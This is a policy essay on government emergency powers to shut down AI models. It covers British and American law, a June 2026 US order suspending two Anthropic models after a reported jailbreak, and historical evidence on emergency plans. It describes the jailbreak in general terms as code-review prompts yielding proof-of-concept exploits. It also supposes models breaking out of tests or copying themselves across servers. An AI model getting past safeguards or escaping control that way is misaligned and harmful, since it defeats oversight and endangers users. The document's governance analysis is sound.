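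The finding that officials could not act quickly also depends on how cautiously one reads the law. Colgan and colleagues ask what authorities could do lawfully, and most of their answers are untested in court. Officials in a hurry can issue an order before its legality is settled, particularly if the company would rather comply than sue.

### What British law allows

In Britain, Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers a single, general emergency power. Parliament defined an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to its security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life, damage to property, and disruption to transport, communications, health services, or supplies of money, food, water or energy. A model disabling hospital computers would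 probably count as an emergency. A model that broke out of a test and copied exam answers would not, although some definitions of loss of control would cover it.

The government uses the power by making emergency regulations. Formally the monarch makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister may do so alone if waiting would cause serious delay. Whoever makes them must be satisfied on several points:

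- An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur.
- The regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some part of it, because existing law might be too slow or too weak.
- The need is urgent.
- Each provision is appropriate and in due proportion to the problem.

The person making the regulations must also state what the emergency is and declare that the regulations are compatible with human rights.

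Regulations that pass these tests can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including confiscating or destroying property, with or without compensation. An order to close a data centre would easily fall within these powers. The regulations cannot change the Human Rights Act, ban strikes, introduce military conscription or create an offence punishable by more than three months in prison. Courts can also strike them down.

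The regulations expire after 30 days at most, though the government can make new ones. Ministers must put them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Parliament can also amend or cancel them. These limits are much tighter than those in the American export rules, but Parliament votes only after the regulations take effect, so if a minister closed a data centre for an afternoon, the closure would be over before Parliament debated it.

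British regulations cannot shut down a server in Virginia, and American companies develop many of the models that British people use. Ministers have also never used the power in circumstances like these. They did not use it even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they relied on public health law and a new act instead. The act that grants the power sets a trigger, a time limit and a requirement for a vote, but it does not tell a minister which machine to switch off or whom to call, so a plan would have to include those details.

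### The order of June 12

The June 2026 case in the United States began with a fear of misuse, as officials worried that people could get a model to help them with hacking. Nobody claimed that a model had escaped human control, so the case is not an example of responding to a loss of control. It is still the best evidence so far of how a government uses an existing power on a new model.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against this kind of use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems.

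Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then found a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and about a day of frantic activity followed, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

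The government has not published the letter. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that it required Anthropic to get US approval before foreign nationals could use either model. Anthropic said this applied to foreigners inside and outside the country, including its own employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not itself order a general shutdown.

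The directive led to a shutdown because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued that evening, announced that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic later explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that people usually open an account with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. Even a perfect check would not have kept the models' answers from foreigners, because nothing in the directive stopped an American from passing them on.

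This had a side effect on privacy. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls based on users' nationality. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could collect information about nationality, and presumes that it did so to comply.

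The order stopped customers from using the models, but it did not require Anthropic to stop running them. As far as its terms are known, the company's American employees could have continued to use both. Restricting who can log in makes some sense if the danger is a foreign hacker with an account, but it would not stop a model acting on its own, which officials would need to shut down.

### What was in dispute

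The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and about what happened before the letter.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, presented it in public. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that people could get past Fable 5's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyberweapon. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, putting its consumer product ahead of safety, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls.

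Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company added that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published after two more weeks of testing, reports that in one case the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

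Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but many security professionals agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the controls. Its signatories argued that models of this class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. They also argued that the jailbreak only allowed people to review code for security, which is everyday defensive work.

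Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported that over 40 people had signed by the Sunday evening, including the chief executive of the security company Sophos and a security researcher at Nvidia. The number later passed 100. The signatories complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". People familiar with Amazon's concerns described the jailbreak in similar terms in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They mentioned "proofs of concept", short programs that demonstrate a flaw and that security teams often use when repairing one. These programs can also help an attacker get started, so the two sides may partly have been describing the same thing in different words.

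One signatory, Katie Moussouris, had better information than most because Anthropic had privately shared the research paper with her. She runs the security company Luta Security and created Microsoft's programme of rewards for reporting software flaws. Moussouris concluded that the researchers had asked the model the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, Anthropic requested her assessment before the government imposed the controls. The company therefore seems to have known about the finding in advance, which fits Sacks's claim that officials raised it first, but does not show whether officials gave Anthropic a fair chance to fix it.

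The public technical evidence favours Anthropic. The government may have had reasons it could not reveal, but it has not published a technical case that anyone could check.

### Was the order lawful?

Lawyers mostly agreed that the government had a legal argument and that nobody had tried it before. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the legal basis was at least plausible on its face, and that its strength depends on what Commerce was controlling.

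The control could have applied to the model's weights, which are the easiest part to treat as a technology. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and customers receive only the model's answers. A control on the weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers the company needed to fix the jailbreak.

The government could instead have been controlling the model's answers. The export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes instructions for a cyberattack. But most questions people ask a model have nothing to do with cyberattacks. Commerce would need to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate those instructions from other answers, which was the point in dispute.

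The broadest possibility is that Commerce was controlling any use of the model by a foreigner. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that runs on American servers. Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that members doubted existing law covered it.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the likely instrument as an "is informed" letter. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly, usually to stop a chip company from selling to particular buyers in China. This one was new in its breadth, covering every foreign national in the world. It also sharply changed policy, since the administration had dropped Biden's export controls on AI models in 2025 as too burdensome.

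Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, challenged the order in court on June 23, saying that losing access threatened its survival. Rasser reports that the company relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. The doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's decision in February 2026 to strike down tariffs that the administration had imposed under emergency powers. Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of suing. This was probably sensible for the company, but it meant that the party best placed to argue the main legal question didn't do so in court.

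### How the suspension ended

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of American organisations. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) puts the number at roughly 100. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, though only for users the government had approved. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

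By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also rejects harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* describes such commitments as a condition of restoration. But the government did not publish a rule stating what justified the order or what was enough to end it. Maldonado observes that the two sides settled the matter in private letters, so other companies could not learn from the case how to avoid the same treatment.

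Much of the harm fell on customers. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, and British lawmakers pointed out that hospitals were using it when it was shut down. Maldonado expects careful buyers to spread their work across several suppliers, and foreign buyers to look more favourably on Chinese models, which American officials cannot withdraw.

### What the case says about planning

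The R Street Institute sees the case as proof that officials will use a power like this loosely. Lutnick acted against a single company on a third party's claim, without notice or published criteria. Other models could reportedly do the same things, but the government left them alone. It had also been in a dispute with Anthropic for months. Earlier in 2026, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with the company. R Street warns that any later administration could now use the order as a precedent against any company it finds inconvenient.

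None of this proves that the order was a punishment. In the same month the administration reportedly asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to approved organisations, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. But outsiders cannot tell a security decision from a political one if officials keep their reasons private. Just Security notes that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining what the threat was and how a company could remove it.

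Rasser thinks the main failure was the lack of any trusted process for checking the claim and choosing a proportionate response. Without one, officials had to choose between doing nothing and an export ban that took two models offline everywhere. Maldonado likewise argues that the government could have privately told Anthropic about the flaw and set a deadline for fixing it, as security researchers routinely do with software companies. The best evidence for this view is that officials did find a narrower measure, the partial release of Mythos 5, two weeks after imposing the ban.

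Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a middle course in an essay. He argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic's June 12 statement repeated its support for such a power and complained that the government had not followed a process of this kind. Critics may suspect a large developer of wanting rules that it can meet more easily than its smaller rivals can, but Anthropic still supported the power after receiving the letter.

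These two readings are compatible, since officials can be careless with a power and also lack better tools, but they lead to different advice. If the problem is carelessness, a new shutdown power would give officials another power to use carelessly, whereas a written procedure and a narrower power should help if they lack better tools.

The case partly tests whether having a procedure restrains officials. On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models, lasting up to 30 days before release, and ruled out mandatory licensing. R Street complains that the export order then imposed a licensing requirement anyway, with less process than the voluntary review. The existing procedure did not restrain officials, but this was not a fair test of planning. The agencies had not yet published the details of the review, which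 covered models only before release, and the alarm came three days after release.

A modest plan might have made some difference. Rasser remarks that the outcome depended on which chief executive had which cabinet secretary's phone number. With even a one-page contact list, Amazon's report could have gone to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose staff test models, before it reached the Treasury Secretary. The staff might have needed a few days to find, as Anthropic did, that much weaker models could do the same. Lutnick might not have waited for them, though, and only a law requiring a written finding before the order, or soon after it, could have made him.

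Such a law would have to balance fair procedure against speed. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) recommends that Congress exempt a licensing scheme for AI models from the usual public consultation, so that the scheme can keep up with the technology. It also advises Congress to define when a developer becomes legally entitled to a licence, because courts might otherwise strike the scheme down for denying due process. Officials could then not take away a company's licence without a fair procedure. Anthropic had no such protection in June, because it had not needed a licence until that Friday afternoon.

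## Do emergency plans written in advance restrain governments or tempt them?

The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models is only one case. Governments have been writing plans for war and insurrection for much longer, and some of those plans are now public. Researchers have also compared how emergency law works in more than a hundred countries.

Some people who have studied this record expect a ready plan to tempt a government to declare an emergency, because doing so is easier once the orders are drafted. Others expect a plan to restrain a government, because people writing rules in calm times will set limits that a frightened cabinet would not.

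### The case that plans tempt

Without a plan, a minister who wants to close a data centre has to find a legal basis, get someone to draft an order and persuade colleagues to support it. This takes time, and any of those people may object. A plan removes the delay, as intended, but also most of the chances to object. Officials who rehearse a drastic measure every year may also come to regard it as routine.

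The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben made the most sweeping version of this argument in *State of Exception* (2003). He traces how governments from revolutionary France to the present have suspended the law to save the state, and argues that they have turned a rare measure into a normal way of ruling. A central example is Germany, where Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let the president suspend basic rights to restore order. By Agamben's count, governments used it more than 250 times. Hitler's government suspended those rights the day after the Reichstag fire in February 1933 and never restored them, so Nazi rule was legally a twelve-year state of emergency. Agamben doubts that better drafting would help, because a rule that lets governments suspend the law cannot control what they do afterward.

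This theory is a poor guide to whether a particular emergency is real. In February 2020, Agamben called Italy's first measures against the coronavirus irrational and unfounded. Within weeks, hospitals in Lombardy were running out of intensive-care beds.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a version of this argument about dangers that could end humanity. They call governments' use of emergency powers to reassert their authority the "Stomp Reflex". They argue that the more people fear a threat, the stronger the powers a government can justify, and that people fear nothing more than extinction. They add that mass panic in disasters is a myth, but that elites do panic and exploit catastrophes.

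Cremer and Kemp's main historical case is nuclear weapons. The threat of sudden war led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack, and the armed forces and intelligence agencies became much more secretive. They conclude that the country became less democratic without necessarily becoming safer. The case closely resembles AI because the argument for concentrating power was speed, and because the arrangement has no end date while the weapons exist. It is weaker evidence about planning, because the speed of missiles would have pushed a government in the same direction whether or not it had written plans in advance.

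New Humanist, a British magazine, made a similar case about AI in its Winter 2025 issue. It warned that in a future panic, experts might dismiss judicial review and expiry dates as luxuries, and that "panics fade, but laws linger". It called for laws that are limited in scope and that people can debate and challenge. Many supporters of planning want the same kind of laws, which are easiest to pass when there is no crisis.

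### The case that plans restrain

In *Contracting for Catastrophe*, the economist Voigt (2021) asks whether rational citizens would agree to put emergency powers in their constitution. Voigt finds the usual justifications weak because legislatures can act quickly when frightened, and most constitutions are recent enough to have accounted for modern threats.

Voigt's own justification starts from the claim that, after an attack, people focus on how terrible it was and neglect how unlikely it is to happen again. They therefore demand drastic measures, and politicians who want to be re-elected supply them. Citizens who know this about themselves have a reason to commit themselves to rules in advance. They would choose strict rules, under which several bodies would have to agree that an emergency exists, the government would gain few extra powers, courts could review its actions, and every special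 measure would lapse when the emergency ended.

The last of these rules gives an emergency regime an advantage over improvised legislation, which often becomes permanent. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, a broad counter-terrorism law, 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Voigt cites this speed to show that a legislature can act fast enough without emergency powers, while Cremer and Kemp cite it to show what fear can produce. Both readings are fair. A government without a plan will still act, and it will write its rules when it is least likely to think about limits.

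The argument that advance plans restrain governments is weakest where it assumes that whoever writes the rules wants limits. Voigt concedes that many emergency constitutions probably served the ruling elites who created them. Emergency powers can be useful to a government that never invokes them, since hinting at their use may be enough to make the opposition more cautious. A plan for AI loss of control would probably come from the ministry that expects to carry it out. Even when drafting calmly before a crisis, that ministry may prefer a broad power to a narrow one, so the argument for restraint is much stronger if a legislature helps draft the plan.

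Voigt also sees little use in specifying exactly which events justify an emergency, since nobody can foresee them all, and considers it more promising to increase the number of people who must agree. This is relevant to AI because loss of control still has no agreed definition.

### Should the law provide for emergencies at all?

Oren Gross, a law professor, would rather keep extreme powers out of the law. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Gross argues that governments will sometimes break the law in a grave crisis, and that stretching the law to cover their actions damages it for ordinary times. Under the paper's "extra-legal measures" model, officials may act illegally if they believe they need to, but must then admit it in public. The public decides afterwards, through its legislature, courts or elections, whether to excuse or punish them. Officials cannot know the verdict in advance, and Gross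 expects this uncertainty to make them careful.

Voigt objects that this model does not explain how a country returns to normal, and that it fits badly with the rule of law. The model also depends on disclosure. In June 2026 the Commerce Department did not publish its letter to Anthropic, so the public had little basis for a verdict. Officials could usually find a reason for secrecy about AI, since publishing details of a dangerous technique might help others use it.

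Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, also law professors, argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive during an emergency because it has better information and can act faster and more secretly. They argue that fear doesn't necessarily make the executive's decisions worse, since frightened people may also pay closer attention, and that judges can be frightened too. They also reject the ratchet theory, that each crisis leaves governments permanently stronger, and point out that American governments gave up many wartime powers when the wars ended. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they add that politics and public opinion constrain presidents far more than statutes do.

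If Posner and Vermeule are right, a written plan neither tempts a government nor restrains it very much. But their argument depends on the executive knowing more than anyone else, which is doubtful for AI. Developers know more about their models than any ministry does, as the dispute over Anthropic's models suggested.

These writers would therefore disagree about the earlier hypothetical plan, which lets a minister close any data centre without waiting for a court. Voigt would keep the power but require other people's agreement. Gross would delete it and leave the minister to break the law and answer for it. Posner and Vermeule would leave the matter to the minister's judgement. Agamben would expect the power to spread however anyone drafted it.

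### What governments kept in their safes

Presidential Emergency Action Documents are orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that American officials draft in advance for a president to sign as soon as a catastrophe happens. The practice began under President Eisenhower in the 1950s to prepare for a Soviet nuclear attack. The government has never released one of these documents, and there is no public evidence that a president has ever signed one. Outsiders know about them only from memos, budget requests and other papers that mention them.

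Papers from the first few decades describe drafts that would have let the government:

- detain citizens and foreigners whom it considered dangerous;
- suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention;
- censor communications;
- search homes and seize property under general warrants;
- impose martial law.

Officials have revised the drafts many times since. Records from George W. Bush's presidential library, made public in 2022, show that officials reviewed them after the 2001 attacks. At least one draft concerned the president's powers under the Communications Act, the law that might apply to data centres. The reviewers also noted a 2008 Supreme Court ruling on detainees' rights, which suggests that some drafts still dealt with detention.

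No president is known to have used the draft orders called presidential emergency action documents in about seventy years, even after September 11. This is evidence against the simplest version of the temptation argument, that having a plan leads governments to use it. But the documents can't restrain a president either, because no statute requires the White House to show them to Congress. Nobody outside the executive can object that a draft goes too far, or later complain that a president went beyond it.

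The FBI's detention lists have a worse history. In 1939 its director, J. Edgar Hoover, ordered the bureau to list people to arrest if war came. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, agents used such lists to arrest more than 2,000 Japanese, German and Italian nationals within days. Attorney General Francis Biddle reviewed the list in 1943 and decided that it was unreliable and had no legal basis. He ordered Hoover to stop using it, but Hoover renamed it and continued.

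In July 1950, soon after the Korean War began, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover sent the White House a plan to suspend habeas corpus and detain about 12,000 people, nearly all of them American citizens. No president is known to have approved it. Congress passed its own detention law that September, with narrower criteria and a right to a hearing. According to the Church Committee, a Senate investigation of the 1970s, the FBI and the Justice Department found this law too restrictive and secretly kept using their own standards. The FBI's detention list grew to about 26,000 names by 1954. After Congress repealed the law in 1971, the FBI replaced the list with a new index.

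Nobody used the Cold War lists for mass arrests, so preparing them did not bring about the emergency they were meant for. But almost everything else that critics fear from such plans did happen. The lists survived an order to abolish them and the repeal of the law behind them, and they gave agents a reason to keep watching thousands of people who had committed no crime. The agency also kept a secret plan it preferred, even though a public law had better safeguards.

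The British War Book is a more favorable example of planning. Maurice Hankey, a senior official, and colleagues on the Committee of Imperial Defence compiled it in the years before the First World War. It listed what each department had to do when war threatened and when war began, with telegrams and orders ready to send. The government began the precautionary stage on July 29, 1914, and the war stage on August 4, and both went smoothly. There is little sign that the plan hurried Britain into war, since several days after the first telegrams went out, the cabinet was still divided over whether to fight.

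Germany's war plan in 1914 clearly left its leaders with fewer choices. It required an attack through Belgium almost as soon as the army mobilised. When the Kaiser asked on August 1 to send the troops east instead, the chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, answered that nobody could improvise such a change. The historian A. J. P. Taylor blamed plans of this kind for the outbreak of the war, but most historians now give more weight to political decisions.

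British officials spent years between the wars secretly drafting emergency regulations, which ministers issued in 1939. Regulation 18B let the Home Secretary detain people without trial if "satisfied" that it was necessary. In October 1939, members of Parliament objected that this was too broad, and the government agreed to require "reasonable cause" to believe that a person fell into certain categories. Even in wartime, then, elected politicians would not accept a power as broad as the one officials had drafted in peacetime. But the amendment achieved less than its supporters hoped. In 1940 the government detained more than a thousand people under the regulation, and in 1941 the country's highest court declined to examine whether the Home Secretary's reasons were good.

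During the Cold War, the War Book became a plan for nuclear war. It included a draft bill under which regional commissioners would have governed what was left of the country with almost unlimited powers. Officials rehearsed the plan regularly, but the government never put it into effect, even during the Cuban missile crisis.

The best comparison between a planned and an unplanned measure comes from the United States after Pearl Harbor, where the unplanned one did far more harm. The FBI made its arrests from a list drawn up in advance, and the people it held got individual hearings, although with few rights. President Roosevelt's order of February 1942 followed no such list. Under it, the army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them citizens, without examining anyone's case. Even J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, thought the mass removal unnecessary.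 Voigt treats the internment as a measure that probably did nothing to help win the war.

All these plans were for war or invasion, which are rare and hard to fake. A plan for AI loss of control would have a less obvious trigger, so it is only mildly reassuring that governments did not use their emergency plans for nuclear war.

### The National Emergencies Act

The United States has tested the restraint argument in law. In 1973, a special Senate committee found that four presidential emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933, and that together they gave the president access to about 470 special powers. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. It wrote the act with some care and without pressure from any particular crisis.

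The act requires the president to announce an emergency publicly and name the laws he intends to use, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, and Congress can end it sooner. The act does not define an emergency.

The limits have not worked well. The oldest emergency still in force dates from November 14, 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. Presidents have renewed it every year, and it was more than 46 years old when the list was updated in June 2026. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counts 48 emergencies now in force, while another count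 from early 2026 gives 43. Counting them is hard. For instance, the Brennan Center lists a second Iran emergency, from April 1980, that no president seems to have ended or continued.

Congress lost most of its control in 1983. The original act let the two houses end an emergency by themselves, but the Supreme Court ruled in another case that Congress cannot overrule the executive without presenting a bill to the president. To end an emergency over the president's objection, Congress now needs two-thirds of each house. Goitein (2025) recounts in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border in 2019 to get money for a wall, which Congress had repeatedly refused to provide. Both houses voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued.

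Presidents have also come to declare emergencies more readily. Between 1981 and January 2025 they declared about seven in each four-year term, according to a *New York Times* analysis in The Spokesman-Review (2025), and Trump's second term has far outpaced that. Excluding orders that rely on IEEPA, the sanctions law, Lawfare calculated that Trump was on pace to issue six and a half times as many emergency orders as in the average presidential term this century. That count includes any order or proclamation containing the word "emergency", so some may be minor.

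Most of the emergencies in force only block the property of foreign governments, companies and individuals, so their number makes the situation look worse than it is. The Iran emergency, for example, has not suspended anyone's right to vote. But an expiry date alone has been a weak safeguard, because a yearly deadline does little if the person who wants to keep the power also decides whether to renew it.

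### Do states of emergency weaken democracies?

The best-known statistical study of this question covers 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016. Its first version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019), found that a democracy was 59 percent more likely to erode while under a state of emergency. The revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020), put the figure at 75 percent for the same number of countries and the same years. The difference shows how much the estimate depends on choices in the analysis, although both versions found that erosion was more likely during a state of emergency.

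The two political scientists measured democracy with data from V-Dem, an institute at the University of Gothenburg that collects ratings from more than 3,000 country experts. They explained in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) that the 2019 analysis accounted for economic development, inequality and other factors, and used 54 cases in which a democracy had eroded substantially or collapsed. The percentages are relative, so if a country had a 2 percent chance of starting to erode in an ordinary year, a 75 percent increase would raise it to 3.5 percent.

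A correlation like this could arise in several ways. An emergency may give a leader the means to weaken democracy, or leaders who already intend to weaken it may be the ones who declare emergencies. A coup attempt or an insurgency may also lead to both the emergency and the decline. Turkey, the main example in the Good Authority article, fits all three explanations. After the failed coup of 2016, President Erdoğan used emergency decrees to dismiss more than 140,000 people and close 1,500 civil society groups. But Turkish democracy had already been weakening for years, and the coup attempt was real. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged in 2019 that an emergency may be a symptom of a sick democracy and may also speed up its decline.

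Natural disasters help to separate these explanations because they do not depend on the character of whoever is in office. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, finds that democracy declines after emergencies over domestic crises that people caused, but not after emergencies over natural disasters. If emergency powers alone caused the decline, it should follow natural disasters too. The result therefore favours selection as an explanation for much of the correlation, although a riot may simply be a better pretext than a flood. An AI system out of control would be a crisis that people caused, so it belongs with the emergencies that were followed by democratic decline. Peltz also finds less abuse where the courts and the opposition are strong and the law is well designed.

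*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, considers three ways terrorism might damage a democracy: emergency powers, a growing apparatus of repression, and populist politics. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter most. If the same is true of AI emergencies, some of the worry about an AI plan should shift from the emergency declaration to any permanent offices and capabilities the plan sets up.

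Governments can also rule by decree without formally declaring a national emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government issued so many presidential orders that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree. A study that counts emergency declarations would miss much of this.

The pandemic was closer to an experiment, since one virus reached nearly every country within a few months. Half of all national governments declared a state of emergency in 2020, according to Voigt. Early in the pandemic, V-Dem judged that 48 countries were at high risk of democratic backsliding and 34 at medium risk, while 47 governments had taken measures unlikely to do lasting harm. Another 25 countries had little democracy to lose because they were already closed autocracies.

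In the second quarter of 2021, 83 states had committed no or only minor violations of democratic standards, up from 48 a year earlier, according to V-Dem figures in *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience*. Of the 44 states with major violations by July 2021, 30 were autocracies. In many democracies, courts and parliaments weakened emergency measures or forced governments to withdraw them, occasionally including ones that were useful against the virus.

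This supports Posner and Vermeule's claim that emergency powers can recede, at least in countries with working courts, but gives less support to their faith in the executive. A separate study of the pandemic found that governments that violated democratic standards did not protect public health better than those that upheld them.

### Does it matter how the rules are written?

Most of what researchers know about the design of emergency law comes from Voigt and another economist, Christian Bjørnskov. Nine in ten constitutions now contain emergency provisions. According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of their 2024 book on states of emergency, only 17 countries have ever dropped theirs, and all except Austria later reintroduced such provisions. The grounds for declaring an emergency have also expanded, with the share of emergency constitutions that list disasters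 rising from about 7 percent in 1950 to 38 percent in 2017.

*Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) reports that countries without emergency provisions declare emergencies significantly more often than countries with them. This is the paper's most useful result for the argument that advance plans restrain governments, but the finding is descriptive, so the two groups of countries may differ in other ways. The summary of the updated version (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) no longer mentions it.

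Both versions report that governments declare more emergencies after natural disasters where the law makes declaring one easier, which favours the temptation argument. They do not report the same effect for political turmoil. Procedural hurdles seem to discourage governments from declaring emergencies they could do without, but to make little difference when a government itself feels threatened.

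Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, studied whether emergency powers help in a disaster, using up to 1,511 country-years from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on how easily the government could declare an emergency, and separately on how much power it then gained, such as the power to suspend rights, dissolve parliament, censor the press or seize property. They compared these scores with the number of people killed, controlling for the number affected, the country's income, its type of government and other factors.

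Countries whose constitutions gave the government more emergency power had more deaths from disasters. The estimate implies that, in similar disasters, a country whose constitution grants one standard deviation more power will have about 16 percent more deaths. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the effect. How easy it was to declare an emergency made no significant difference to the death toll overall.

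Bjørnskov and Voigt interpret their results as causal, and think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. They rule out one alternative by showing that disaster-prone countries do not write more generous emergency provisions. But they do not rule out that countries with careless or self-serving governments both write generous provisions and handle disasters badly. One of Bjørnskov and Voigt's own results makes this more plausible. If using the powers caused the deaths, the link between generous provisions and disaster deaths should be stronger in years when the government declared an emergency. They found no significant difference in those years, though their estimate was imprecise.

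The evidence on human rights is also mixed. Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that rights suffer more after a disaster in countries where an emergency is easy to declare, but the relevant estimates for their two rights indices are not statistically significant. They also cite two older studies that contradict each other, one of which found less repression in countries with emergency provisions. The evidence on terrorism is clearer. In *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (2020), a study of 79 countries with Western-style constitutions, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments generally became substantially more repressive after declaring an emergency, and that countries already under one were more likely to suffer further attacks.

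Governments mostly keep to the letter of their emergency rules. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and identified 115 as unlawful, or about one in seven. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, perhaps because a stricter rule is easier to break. This finding counts against Voigt's advice to involve as many bodies as possible, although an unlawful declaration at least gives opponents grounds to challenge it in court.

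Together, these studies give some support to both arguments. Written rules affect what governments do, and generous rules seem to produce worse results than strict ones. But the studies compare constitutions and declarations, not administrative plans, so they bear directly on a law that lets a minister close data centres and only indirectly on a plan for how officials would use that law.

### An AI emergency with no clear end

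Officials might never be able to show that a loss of control was over, as they can when a flood recedes or an enemy surrenders. If a model had copied itself to machines that nobody could identify, a lack of activity would not prove that every copy was gone. Gruetzemacher's escalation ladder keeps each measure in place until officials confirm that the threat has gone, so in such a case the measures might never end. Developers would also go on releasing more capable models, so a government could always find a new reason to renew an emergency over "AI".

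The Iran emergency of 1979 is a more worrying precedent than the nuclear plans that nobody used, because renewing it each year takes only a short notice and no single year is an obvious time to stop. A government could reduce the problem by declaring an emergency over one named model or incident. The June 2026 export controls, which named two models, lasted only 18 days, although they were easier to end because no model had escaped.

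The findings on democratic decline apply less well to AI emergency powers. Leaders in those studies weakened democracy by jailing opponents, closing newspapers and dismissing judges. A power to close data centres doesn't directly help with any of that. It could become more useful to an autocrat as people come to rely on AI models for news and advice, because a minister who can switch off a widely used model without publishing the reason has something close to a power of censorship.

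An AI emergency could also move faster than earlier ones. Parliaments had weeks to respond to the pandemic, and even Regulation 18B could be amended during the war. If a model were spreading between servers, officials might have to act within hours. Voigt's main safeguard is that several independent bodies must agree beforehand, which would be hard to arrange for the first response but could still be required for any extension.

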